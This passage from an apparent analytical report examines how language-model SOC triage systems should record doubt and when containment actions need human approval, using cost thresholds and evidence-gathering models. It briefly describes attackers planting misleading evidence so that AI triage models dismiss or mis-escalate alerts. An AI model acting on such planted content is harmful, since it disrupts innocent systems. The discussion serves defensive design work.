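| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 89 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 85 | 14 |

Only 9 of the 800 runs ended in a wrong verdict, and 195 ended in "uncertain". GPT-5-mini produced no false statements, but in 98 of the quiet runs it requested another round and still returned "uncertain" each time. A SOC using it would have to review every harmless alert by hand, the work it wanted to avoid.

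The scoring hides this trade-off because Eilertsen and colleagues count "uncertain" as an error. The effect is clearest in their comparison test, in which the models saw only a summary of the logs and could not search. Gemma called everything benign, including the attack, and scored 50% for accuracy. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time and scored zero. A manager choosing between the two by this score would pick Gemma, even though it dismissed every attack. Eilertsen and colleagues also write that all the models classified the attack as benign in this test, but 264 of the 400 answers were "uncertain".

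The 100 repetitions measure how consistently a model treats the same two cases, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat others. Larger and newer models might also be uncertain less often. But the test shows that a model can use a middle category sensibly, and that searching resolves much of the doubt.

### How existing products record doubt

Microsoft Sentinel, which collects logs and manages incidents, requires analysts to give a reason when they close an incident. The options are true positive, benign positive ("suspicious but expected"), two kinds of false positive, and undetermined. Microsoft based these options on input from its researchers and customers, so they are a product convention. "Undetermined" keeps the doubt on record, but analysts can choose it only when they close the incident, which removes the case from the queue.

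Microsoft says incidents in Defender, its attack-detection suite, can be classified as true positive, expected activity, false positive or "not set". An analyst who has spent three hours on a case without reaching a conclusion has no label to record that, and a case left at "not set" looks the same as one nobody has opened.

Defender also gives a verdict on each piece of evidence, such as a file, and the verdict partly decides the response. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, an organisation can let the software quarantine malicious files without approval, except in sensitive folders, while any action on a suspicious file requires approval. If the verdict is "no threats found", the software takes no action and asks for no approval, even though the phrase only describes the result of a search. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automated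 investigation* adds an "unknown" verdict for evidence, so a failed check doesn't have to be recorded as "no threats found".

Google Cloud draws the same distinction more sharply, with one verdict for an indicator it considers harmless and another, "undetected", for one that shows no immediate sign of being malicious. In a 2018 discussion at OASIS, the standards body behind STIX, a contributor objected that a scan report with no result would imply that the file was clean, and proposed making the result compulsory.

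In *ESAFE*, McShea, Wright and colleagues (2021) call inconclusive reports the greatest shortcoming of their detection system. For example, it would flag activity that could have been either a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline or a fault in the logging software, and the logs did not contain enough information to tell which. They proposed a category of suspicion for such alerts, which the system would have to show to an analyst rather than dismiss. Each report would also list the missing information needed for a decision.

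McShea and colleagues did not test the proposal, and they acknowledged the burden on analysts, who already spent a great deal of time on alerts with inconclusive evidence, for diminishing returns. A list of missing evidence helps because an analyst who can see that only the change record is missing can make one phone call instead of restarting the investigation.

### Closing a case as benign is also a decision

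Wrongly closing an alert can do more harm than wrongly escalating one, because closing it ends the investigation, while an analyst would go on to examine an escalated alert. A wrong closure also draws no complaint, whereas people notice and complain when a server is isolated by mistake. In Canale's simulation, wrong closures were the main reason that automation contained fewer attacks than people did.

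Some products already make these decisions without human approval. Microsoft's triage agent for Defender investigates supported alerts, closes those it judges to be false alarms, and leaves those it judges to be real threats open for an analyst. It records its reasoning for every alert, but a person has to look through the closed alerts to find a mistake. Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026) describes rules for handling low-severity alerts that took effect after an opt-out period for administrators. These rules select alerts by severity, but a low severity rating does not establish that an alert is harmless.

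Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to make closing an alert harder than escalating it. AIDA needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a search complete enough to justify closing the alert to dismiss it. One model gathers evidence through a search program and proposes a verdict. A second model, which sees the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, challenges that verdict. A third then decides or orders another round of searching, for up to three rounds in all. It must answer yes or no in the last round, so AIDA has no unresolved state either, although with GPT-4.1 every case finished in the first round.

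On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the earlier methods, and nearly all of those it sent were real attacks. It made an average of 4.8 look-ups before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the earlier methods put about the same effort into both.

These numbers make AIDA look better than it is. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter with no AI that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA. AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts, including one of the two in which the intruder gained greater control of a machine. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, but that is a small sample.

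It is also unclear how much the unequal rule contributed to the gain. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first model alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, the same as the full system. Adding the other two models changed only the number of false alarms, which fell from five to one. The improvement in detection probably came from how the first model gathered evidence. It is instructed to record an empty search as an unresolved gap unless the result establishes a harmless explanation, much as an analyst would when keeping a list of missing evidence.

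One of AIDA's cases shows how strict a rule for closing alerts can reasonably be. An employee's account had logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes from an address inside the company. The first model classified the logins as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95, partly because it had found no evidence that established a harmless explanation. The second model's output noted that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and the third model dismissed the alert. The dismissal was correct, but nobody had checked that a mail program was responsible, so under a strict reading of the four states the case was still suspicious. The sample contained 433 successful mail logins, all harmless, and no SOC could investigate each one to that standard. As a workable compromise, a person could approve a standing explanation for such a pattern, with limits such as internal addresses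 and no failed logins, and let the software close the alerts that fit.

Outside those limits, a closure may need its own approval gate. Reviewing every closure would defeat the purpose of automated triage. AIDA dismissed about 1,017 alerts, seven of which were real attacks, so a reviewer would have had to read about 145 alerts for each missed attack. A random sample of 50 would have had about a 70% chance of including none of the seven. Random checks are useful for estimating the error rate over months, but a SOC that wants to catch individual mistakes has to choose which closures to review. Good candidates are those on important servers and those in which a search failed or returned nothing. A search had returned nothing in four of AIDA's seven missed attacks, but also in many harmless alerts.

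### Moving a case between states

A new alert should have no state until someone or something has examined it. If the default were benign, a crash in the triage software would leave every alert in the queue marked benign. In Amazon's cloud security product, for example, every finding starts as "unknown", according to AWS's *verificationState*.

Software can mark a case suspicious without permission, because this takes up only analysts' attention. It can confirm an attack when the evidence is of a kind the SOC has listed in advance, such as a ransom note together with files that no longer open. When the evidence is circumstantial, an analyst should decide. A "true positive" label is not enough to confirm an attack, because AWS counts benign positives, which are accurate findings of harmless or expected activity, as true positives. A playbook that isolated every machine with a true positive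 would isolate the machines in an authorised security test.

Changing a case's status to benign requires a harmless explanation from a source that the suspected intruder could not have written. The change record in the file server case qualifies if only the IT department can edit it. A file name that mentions an authorised repair, like the one in Canale's cover stories, does not qualify, because the intruder could have written it. Software may change the status when a standing explanation covers the case, and an analyst may change it in other cases.

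A suspicious case automatically becomes unresolved when its checks fail or its time runs out. It should never become benign that way. An unresolved case can move to any other state when new evidence arrives, as happened when the administrator called back.

Software should be allowed to reopen a benign case if activity goes beyond the limits of the explanation or if the explanation turns out to be false, for instance because an intruder had taken over the account that filed the change record. It should also reopen the case if the same pattern appears on machines that the explanation does not mention. Changing a case from confirmed to benign is the riskiest move because it may release a compromised machine, so an analyst should have to show what was wrong with the original evidence. Cleaning an infected machine changes the status of the work but does not make the case benign, because the attack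 still happened.

Every state other than confirmed needs an expiry time. In a benign case, this prevents people from using tonight's maintenance to explain away an intrusion next week. In a suspicious case, it keeps the investigation from waiting indefinitely for evidence. McShea and colleagues warn that the data an analyst wants may never arrive, and that patient attackers spread their activity over periods long enough for a system to stop tracking it. When an unresolved case expires, it should go back to a person for a decision.

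Earlier entries should stay in the record when the state changes. AIDA does this with a log that its components can add to but not overwrite. In the file server case, an approver reading such a log at 22:25 would see that the analyst had cleared the archiving job an hour earlier, and what that clearance covered.

### What each state permits

An incident's recorded state limits which responses anyone may propose. If the case is still open, the useful response is often a holding action, which is a limited, reversible containment step that ends at a set time while the investigation continues. In the payroll case, this could mean making the folder read-only for an hour, which would stop the encryption there and leave the rest of the server in use.

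| State | Containment it permits | Other work it permits or requires | Whether the case can close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | None; lift any containment already in place | Watch for activity outside the explanation | Yes, within the limits of the explanation |
| Suspicious | A holding action | Run the listed checks; save logs that might disappear | No |
| Confirmed | Full containment of the affected asset | Look for other affected assets; remove the intruder | Only after the clean-up |
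| Unresolved | A holding action, or fuller containment if a person accepts the risk of being wrong | Save evidence; seek a new source; give the decision to a named person | Only if a named person accepts the risk, and the record still reads "unresolved" |

A permitted response may still need approval. Even when an attack is confirmed, isolating a payment server is usually more disruptive than isolating a laptop, though both are full containment. Containment may also not be worthwhile. Most of the attack alerts in the test by Tsegai and colleagues came from someone probing a website for weaknesses, which is a real attack but seldom a reason to take the site offline. The need for approval can also depend on the number of machines. In Defender, an automated investigation needs approval before it spreads to ten or more further devices, according to Microsoft's *Overview of automated investigations*.

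### Whether a probability would do better

A statistician might object that four labels throw away information. One suspicious case can have a 5% chance of being an attack and another a 90% chance, and an approver should treat them very differently. Calibrated probabilities would preserve the difference. If probabilities are calibrated, 70% of the cases rated at 70% turn out to be attacks. They might also have prevented some of the wrong dismissals in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, because a calibrated model would have reported about an 18% chance of an attack after an empty search, and few people would mistake that for an all-clear.

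A calibrated probability is hard to get because it requires many incidents with known outcomes, and most security operations centers confirm few serious attacks in a year. Attackers also change their methods, so last year's frequencies may be misleading.

A single number also doesn't show whether any checks remain, which an investigator needs to know. In the file server case, an analyst might reasonably have put the chance of an attack at 60% both at 22:10, when there were still checks to run, and at 22:25, when there were none. A fuller statistical model could include the likely result of every possible check, but someone would have to estimate those likelihoods too. Nobody can verify a 60% estimate from one case in the way a colleague can verify that a change record exists.

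A SOC can record both a probability and a state, using the probability to rank cases within each state and the state to limit what anyone may do about them. The two will sometimes conflict. For example, a model may estimate a 1% chance of an attack when nobody has found a harmless explanation. If there are thousands of such alerts a day, a manager may reasonably decide to close them all. The record should then show that the manager accepted a 1% risk, because an analyst who later reads "benign" will assume that somebody checked.

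## Working out which containment actions need approval

If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 60% and the estimate is sound, that is more than enough to justify isolating a bookkeeper's laptop, but it may be too little to justify taking a payment server offline. The two cases differ in how much harm a mistake would do and how much damage the attacker could do while somebody decided. Responders can combine these quantities in a short calculation to identify which actions should wait for a person's approval.

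### The costs of acting, asking and doing nothing

Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *L* the loss if nobody ever contains it, and *C* the loss from a wrongful containment. The attacker keeps working while a person decides, so let *F* be the share of *L* that becomes unavoidable in that time. Approvers also make mistakes, so let *s* be the chance that they approve a correct containment and *f* the chance that they approve a wrong one. For now, this model leaves out the value of the approver's own time.

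| Choice | Average cost if the attack is real | Average cost if the activity is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | *C* |
| Ask the approver | *L*[1 − *s*(1 − *F*)] | *fC* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

During a real attack, the approver agrees to the action with probability *s*, and approval prevents the part of the loss that is still avoidable, (1 − *F*)*L*. Asking therefore prevents a loss of *s*(1 − *F*)*L* on average, and the organisation loses the rest of *L*.

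Overall, acting costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average and doing nothing costs *pL*. Acting is cheaper when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Compared with acting, asking saves (1 − *f*)*C* when the activity is harmless, because the approver rejects that share of the wrong requests. It costs an extra *L*[1 − *s*(1 − *F*)] when the attack is real. The comparison is easiest to write in odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of none, so that a 75% chance is odds of 3. Acting beats asking when:

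*p* / (1 − *p*) > (1 − *f*)*C* / (*L*[1 − *s*(1 − *F*)])

Compared with doing nothing, asking saves *s*(1 − *F*)*L* in a real attack and costs *fC* otherwise. Asking beats doing nothing when:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *fC* / (*s*(1 − *F*)*L*)

Asking is the best choice between these two odds. For some alerts to fall between them, the odds at which asking starts to pay must be lower than the odds at which acting takes over. When we compare the two expressions, *C* and *L* cancel, leaving:

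*f* < *s*(1 − *F*)

Whether asking for approval can ever be worthwhile therefore depends on whether the share of the loss that the approver saves in real attacks is larger than the share of mistakes the approver lets through, not on how much money is at stake. If an approver sees only what the software saw, and agrees with it equally often whether it is right or wrong, *f* equals *s* and asking is never worthwhile, however slow the attack.

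The calculation assumes that correct containment causes no loss itself and stops all further loss. It also assumes that a wrong rejection loses all of *L*, as if nobody would look at the case again, which makes asking for approval look worse than it is in a SOC that keeps investigating. The approver's error rates are assumed to be the same for obvious and difficult cases. Finally, the calculation assumes that the system chooses only once and can't wait to learn more. Waiting would need a separate analysis.

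### A laptop and a customer-facing server

The figures below are illustrative. In every row, the approver approves 90% of correct containments (*s* = 0.9).

| Case | *L* | *C* | *F* | *f* | Asking pays | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff laptop | $100,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Above 2% |
| Server, slow attack | $500,000 | $400,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | From 33% to 68% | Above 68% |
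| Server, fast attack | $500,000 | $400,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Above 44% |
| Server, fast attack, better approver | $500,000 | $400,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | From 15% to 57% | Above 57% |

For the laptop, *s*(1 − *F*) is 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 chance of approving a mistake. The system should isolate the laptop whenever the chance of an attack is above about 2%, and otherwise leave it alone. Many cases above 2% will still be only suspicious, which permits only a holding action, so the isolation should be easy to undo and should expire unless somebody renews it.

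In a slow attack on the server, only a tenth of the avoidable damage happens while waiting for approval. At a 50% chance of an attack, doing nothing costs $250,000 on average, acting without approval costs $200,000, and asking first costs $147,500. Asking therefore saves $52,500 compared with acting without approval, even though this approver allows half of the mistaken actions.

When the attack is fast enough to make half the loss unavoidable, asking that approver is no longer worthwhile. Some of the alerts that would have gone to the approver now trigger automatic isolation, but those between 33% and 44% lead to no containment.

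If the approver lets through only one mistake in ten, asking for approval is worthwhile again from about 15% to 57%, even in the fast attack. An organisation that wants to keep people in control of its servers can therefore shorten the decision or improve the approver's judgement. Working out how to measure *s* and *f* is part of designing the approval request.

*F* is hard to measure from published response times, because they can leave out the time a person takes to decide. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that recommends containment to an analyst, and reports a median of 6.3 seconds for the whole cycle, including human approval. But its breakdown of the cycle stops when the recommendation appears on the screen, so it omits the time the analyst takes to read it and decide, which largely determines *F*.

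### Adding the approver's time

Asking saves the most when acting and doing nothing are equally costly, at *p* = *C*/(*C* + *L*). The saving there is:

[*CL* / (*C* + *L*)] × [*s*(1 − *F*) − *f*]

If a review costs more than the maximum it can save, asking for approval is never worthwhile. For the server in the slow attack, the maximum saving is about $69,000, far more than an analyst's time costs. For the laptop, even the better approver saves at most about $690, and asking saves money only when the chance of an attack is between about 0.4% and 3.2%. At 1%, the approver would read 99 harmless requests for every real attack. Half an hour of an analyst's time might cost less than the saving on one such request, but a thousand requests would form a queue, and the delay would raise *F* for all of them.

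*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also uses costs to determine when people should approve actions. In its simplest model, people review every action if the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. In a fuller version, unreviewed errors build on one another, which favours reviewing a share of the actions. People then review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm is about a third of the review cost, and nearly all of them when it is 80% of that cost.

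That model assumes that a review takes no time and catches every error. Under it, isolating the laptop at a 50% chance of an attack would require approval, because the expected harm of a wrongful isolation is $1,000 and a review costs much less. But waiting for the approver would allow an average of $27,500 in damage that immediate isolation would have prevented. A model without *F* and *s* is better suited to an agent that files expense claims than to one that responds to intruders.

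*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a fallible reviewer who approves responses to 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. When the reviewer checks every alert instead of 12% of them, the chance that harmless activity triggers a response falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. The chance of acting on a real attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the reviewer now rejects responses to a tenth of all detected attacks.

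They conclude that it is best to review only some of the alerts, but their equations don't support this. Both error rates change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed, so if the loss from each type of error is fixed, reviewing either everything or nothing minimizes the expected loss. With their inputs, in which 2% of events are attacks, reviewing everything is better unless a missed attack causes more than about 68 times as much loss as a wrongful containment. If half the loss from an attack became unavoidable during the review, that figure would fall to about 12.

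The all-or-nothing result follows from choosing alerts for review at random. A SOC does better by choosing them according to *p*, *C* and *L*, so that the approver sees the uncertain server cases and none of the laptops. The simulation's inputs are all synthetic, so its percentages illustrate the trade-off but don't estimate it for any real SOC.

### What makes a containment costly

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight of AI agents to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A SOC can use the cost rule to weigh such factors against one another, mostly through *C*.

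Shortening override latency, the time a person takes to notice and undo a mistake, can replace some approval gates because mistakes don't last as long. Suppose the server's $400,000 represents four hours offline at $100,000 an hour. If a person could override a wrongful isolation within half an hour, *C* would fall to $50,000. In the slow attack, asking for approval would then be worthwhile from about 6% to 21% instead of from 33% to 68%, and the system could act alone on many cases that used to need approval.

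Vallabhaneni and colleagues require their system to write a rollback script for every containment it proposes, so that an analyst can undo the action with one click. But they are inconsistent about which actions are reversible. One passage gives wiping data as an example of an irreversible action, while another puts disconnecting a machine in the irreversible group that needs approval. Reconnecting a machine doesn't recover the orders that customers placed elsewhere while it was offline. *C* should include these lasting consequences as well as the work of undoing the command.

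A narrower action is another way to reduce *C*. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), an outside party rated the availability of each machine from 1 to 5. Shutting down an application counted as losing the full rating, and restricting its network connections counted as losing half. The one-half figure is an assumption, but if it held for the server, the range for asking in the slow attack would drop to about 20% to 51%. The narrower action helps only if it also stops the attack.

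Many cheap containment actions can add up to one expensive action with a large blast radius. Suppose a faulty update makes 400 laptops raise the same alert within a minute. With a 2% threshold for each laptop, the software might isolate all of them, which would cost $800,000 if the alerts are false. The SOC should treat the 400 decisions as a single action, because they share one cause and are probably all right or all wrong. If the attack suggested by the alerts would cost the company $1 million, isolating the laptops is better than doing nothing only when the probability of a real attack is above 44%.

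A containment action can also affect machines other than the one it targets. Isolating the server that translates names into network addresses can stop every application that relies on it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose testing each action on a simulated copy of the network first to detect these effects. Their published experiments measure speed and detection accuracy, but not how often the simulation would detect such effects.

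Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, multiply both the damage from an attack and the cost of responding by a score for the target's importance, from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. This leaves the ratio of damage to cost unchanged, so in their scheme the target's importance never affects whether to respond. A more important target does make a review more valuable, because doubling both *C* and *L* doubles the maximum saving from asking.

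Importance changes the thresholds when it affects *C* and *L* differently. Few people would notice if a backup server lost its connection for an hour, but losing the backups to ransomware could be ruinous, so the system should isolate the server readily. A public website that holds no personal data may be the opposite, because disconnecting it would be very disruptive and an intruder would find little to steal.

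### When even a correct containment is costly

It is reasonable to assume that correct containment costs nothing for a laptop, but not for a busy server, because customers can't place orders on an isolated server whether or not there was an intruder on it. If isolation costs $400,000 in both cases, acting beats doing nothing only when *pL* exceeds *C*, which raises the threshold from 44% to 80%. There is also no longer a range in which asking for approval is worthwhile, even in the slow attack, because correct containment would save only a net $100,000 and the delay would reduce that by half.

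In this example, leaving the server running is the cheapest choice at a 60% chance of an attack. Few security managers would like that result, which is a reason to look for a narrower containment, such as blocking the server's outgoing connections while it continues to take orders. The laptop's threshold stays at 2% because $2,000 is small compared with $100,000 in either case.

Containment can also destroy evidence. Switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the only copy of the attacker's program or the key that encrypted the files. Isolating the machine from the network preserves that memory if the power stays on, although the attacker's program might detect the lost connection and delete itself. Without this evidence, investigators may miss other machines involved in a real attack, and an outage caused by a false alarm can last longer because nobody can show that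 the machine is safe. A playbook that switches machines off should therefore copy the memory first or account for the lost evidence in both cases.

In factories and hospitals, a mistaken containment action can injure people. Cutting off an industrial controller may leave operators unable to see or adjust a physical process, and reconnecting it doesn't repair equipment that overheated in the meantime. Cutting off a laboratory system can delay the results a doctor needs. When the HSE switched off its systems in 2021, hospitals across Ireland had to cancel services.

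Leaving an intruder in such systems can also injure people, so *L* rises along with *C*, and their ratio may be impossible to estimate. It is more workable to exclude some actions from automation, such as disconnecting equipment that keeps a patient alive or a process stable, whatever the value of *p*. The software can still cut the connection between the office network and the plant if engineers have checked that the plant runs safely without that connection.

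The right approver for the remaining actions is often an engineer or clinician who knows what the equipment is doing at that moment. Their knowledge should lower *f*, but they are hard to reach. Aljumaily and colleagues observe that specialised expertise in industrial security is scarce. Waiting for the one qualified person on shift raises *F*.

### Earlier versions of the rule

Machine learning researchers call handing a case to someone else the reject option. Chow worked out the best way to use it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, handing over a case carries a penalty of *c*, and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. The software should answer yes when *p* is above 1 − *c*, answer no when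 *p* is below *c*, and hand over anything in between. With *c* = 0.2, it hands over cases where *p* is between 20% and 80%.

The rule derived here reduces to Chow's rule when *C* and *L* both equal 1 and using the approver has the same average cost *c* whether or not the attack is real. Incident response requires the more general rule because the two errors rarely do equal harm and delay harms the organisation only when there is an attack.

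*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) decides whether a human or a machine should detect a failure by comparing the misses and false alarms of both, how bad each outcome would be, and how likely a failure is. The same reasoning applies to software that interrupts people. Mutlu's summary of Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes two probability thresholds that determine whether the software acts alone, opens a dialogue with the user or does nothing.

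Medicine uses the same formulas, with a diagnostic test in place of the approver, to choose between treating a patient, testing first and doing neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. The share of sick patients the test detects corresponds to *s*(1 − *F*), so an approver who takes too long is like a test that misses sick patients. The test's false-positive rate corresponds to *f*.

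Lee and colleagues applied similar reasoning to intrusion response. They scored each kind of attack for the damage it would do and for the burden of responding to it. Their system responded only if the damage score was at least as high as the response score. Taking full control of a machine scored 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for response. Scanning a network for weaknesses scored 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for response, so the system only logged it.

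On data from a simulated military network, doing nothing resulted in a penalty of 38,256 points. Systems that responded to every attack they detected had penalties between 27,105 and 28,255. Adding a rule to ignore attacks whose damage score was lower than their response score reduced the penalties by about 9%, to between 24,646 and 25,776. Scans were the only kind of attack that met this condition. A perfect detector with the same rule would have had a penalty of 24,046.

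Their rule treats the detector's verdict as certain, so it has no *p* and gives no reason to seek human approval. Their wider model includes damage done before the response, much like *F*, but the experiment set it to zero. The model also assumes that a wrongful response costs as much as a denial-of-service attack on the same asset. This is a useful way to estimate *C*, since many organisations have already worked out what an outage would cost them.

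Learning to defer extends the reject option by using records of an expert's past decisions to train software to hand over the cases that the expert is likely to handle better. A SOC could then replace the single values of *s* and *f* with estimates for each kind of alert, but its approvers may differ too much for one set of estimates to fit them all. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts escalated 17%, 24% and 62% of the same queue of alerts. Software trained on one analyst's decisions could badly misjudge when to ask another.

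### Unreliable probabilities

The calculation treats *p* as known, but Canale found that a language model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. Chow's rule also treats probabilities as known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

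An error in *p* does harm only when it moves a case across a threshold, and a small error near a threshold costs little. Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance of an attack on the server in the slow case, and acts. If the true chance is 60%, it should have asked for approval, and the mistake costs $23,000 on average. If the true chance is 30%, it should have done nothing, and the average cost is $130,000. For the laptop, much larger errors do no harm, because almost any credible alert is above the 2% threshold.

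Past outcomes can give a better estimate of *p* than the software's confidence. If Canale's simulated company had one attack a day, only about 13% of the automatic isolations would be correct, which gives a rough value for *p*. At the costs used here, isolating laptops would still be worthwhile, but isolating servers would not. Canale concludes that automatic containment suits a narrow set of actions with high confidence and a low blast radius. The cost rule also supports limiting the blast radius, but it requires very little confidence to isolate a laptop.

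Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested correcting a model's probabilities and using a cost-based escalation threshold. They assumed a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. With one of their models, escalating only alerts rated at least 50% likely to be attacks missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. Using corrected probabilities and the 9.1% threshold reduced the misses to 77 but increased the false alarms to 18,007.

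Much of that improvement may come from the lower threshold, since the two changes weren't tested separately. The decision was also whether to escalate an alert or close it, so a false alarm took up only an analyst's attention. If each of the 18,007 false alarms had isolated a server, the disruption would have been disastrous.

When an alert is unlike anything the software has seen, the probability it reports isn't meaningful. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls handing over such a case novelty rejection, and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, in which the case is familiar but the evidence doesn't settle it. The cost rule deals only with ambiguity, so the software needs a separate check of how closely an alert resembles past cases. If the alert is of a new kind, a person should decide, even if the software reports a probability of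 95%. When the attack might be fast, a holding action can limit the damage while the person decides.

### Guessed losses

Nobody knows in advance what an intrusion will cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that methods based on error costs rely on figures that are usually unknown in practice. *Survivor* (2019), which describes a system for containing intrusions inside a running computer, rates responses with words such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable. Lee and colleagues also warn that trying to quantify every cost usually produces misleading results.

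The rule doesn't need precise dollar estimates. If the approver's time is ignored, the thresholds depend only on the ratio of *C* to *L*, so a manager can judge that a compromised laptop is about fifty times as bad as a wrongly isolated one without putting a dollar value on either. If the true ratio were ten, the laptop's threshold would rise from 2% to 9%, which would still permit isolation on modest evidence. The test of whether asking can ever be worthwhile, *f* < *s*(1 − *F*), uses neither cost. The ratio matters more for the server. If *L* were $1 million instead of $500,000, the range for asking in the slow attack would fall from 33%–68% to 20%–51%.

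A manager may refuse to isolate laptops at a 2% chance of an attack. Doctors show a similar reluctance. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations favor treating one form of tuberculosis once its probability reaches around 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors give more weight to harm they cause by treating a healthy patient than to harm they allow by leaving a sick one untreated. Another is that the calculations omit real drawbacks of treatment, such as pressure on a crowded clinic. The manager's reluctance could likewise be a bias, or it could reflect a drawback not counted in the $2,000, such as employees no longer reporting problems because they fear losing their laptops. A SOC should find out which explanation applies before overriding either the manager or the calculation.

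### Attackers who provoke containment

An attacker can use automatic containment to do damage by making harmless machines look compromised, for example by planting details like those that misled the models in OpenSec. Fifty such laptop isolations, at $2,000 each, would cost as much as the compromise they were meant to prevent. The rule is applied to one decision at a time, so all 50 would pass if the planted evidence kept *p* above 2%.

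In such a case the attack is real, but the software isolates a machine that had no part in it. The SOC therefore has to estimate *p* for each asset and ignore evidence that the suspected intruder could have written. It also needs a limit on the total number of automatic isolations, after which a person takes over.

An approver helps against this only if they know something the attacker couldn't plant. If they see only the convincing evidence the software saw, as an approver would have in Microsoft's account lockouts, *f* could approach *s*, and asking for approval would add delay without preventing the mistake. The approver could get independent information by phoning the machine's user or checking how many similar requests have arrived in the past hour.

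Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their results shift towards more human review if an adversary exploits the automated response. But if every action needs approval, an attacker can keep the approver busy with a flood of false requests. And an attacker who learns that laptops are isolated in seconds, while isolating a server needs a person's approval, has a good reason to reach a server first.

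## Choosing between acting now and gathering more evidence

The cost rule assumed that the SOC decides once, using the evidence it already has. In practice, an analyst can often run one more check before deciding, while the attack continues.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth making only if some possible result would change what the SOC does, and only if the result arrives while the change can still help. Its value is:

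*V* = *N* − *R* − *K*

*N* is the average loss from the best action available now. *R* is the average loss if the SOC sees the check's result first and then takes the best action for that result, with each result weighted by its probability. *K* is the loss from running the check, including any damage the attacker does in the meantime. If the same action is best after every result, *R* equals *N* and the check only adds *K*.

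In the earlier example of the customer-facing server, the illustrative losses were $500,000 for an uncontained attack and $400,000 for a wrongful isolation. Suppose an unfamiliar program has now appeared on that server, and the analyst puts the chance of an attack at 50%. If the program is ransomware, it will do no damage until it encrypts the server 20 minutes from now. Isolating the server takes one minute and would prevent the encryption. The analyst could also spend two minutes comparing the program with its supplier's published list of genuine files. This check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not there is an attack.

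| Choice | Cost if it is an attack | Cost if it is harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Leave the server alone | $500,000 | 0 | $250,000 |
| Check, then decide | $50,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |

A result that points to an attack raises the chance of one to 90%, so the analyst isolates the server. The opposite result lowers it to 10%, so the analyst leaves the server running. Checking first saves $155,000 compared with isolating at once, minus the cost of two minutes of the analyst's time.

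If a check with the same accuracy took 25 minutes, the ransomware would finish before the result came, so waiting would cost at least $250,000 on average. In practice, the SOC also has to guess the deadline. A 10% chance of encryption starting during the two-minute check would reduce the saving to $132,500. The saving would disappear only if that chance reached about 69%.

The two-minute check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Isolating this server is the better choice when the chance of an attack is above 44%. If the analyst starts at 95%, a reassuring result lowers the chance only to 68%, so the server goes offline either way. For this server, the check can change the decision only if the starting chance is between about 8% and 88%. Isolating the staff laptop is the better choice above about 2%. At a starting chance of 50%, a reassuring result still leaves a 10% chance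 of an attack, so the SOC should isolate the laptop first and investigate afterwards.

### Gathering or acting in a simulated chemical plant

*Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) uses 1,990 simulated faults and disturbances in a chemical plant to measure how often investigating first is the best choice. In the central case, the readings from a group of sensors stop changing because either the network link that carries them has failed or the module that digitises them has frozen. Either way, the plant's controller keeps using the old values, so the plant drifts towards an automatic shutdown in the same way. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module about an hour. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the right cause 97% of the time.

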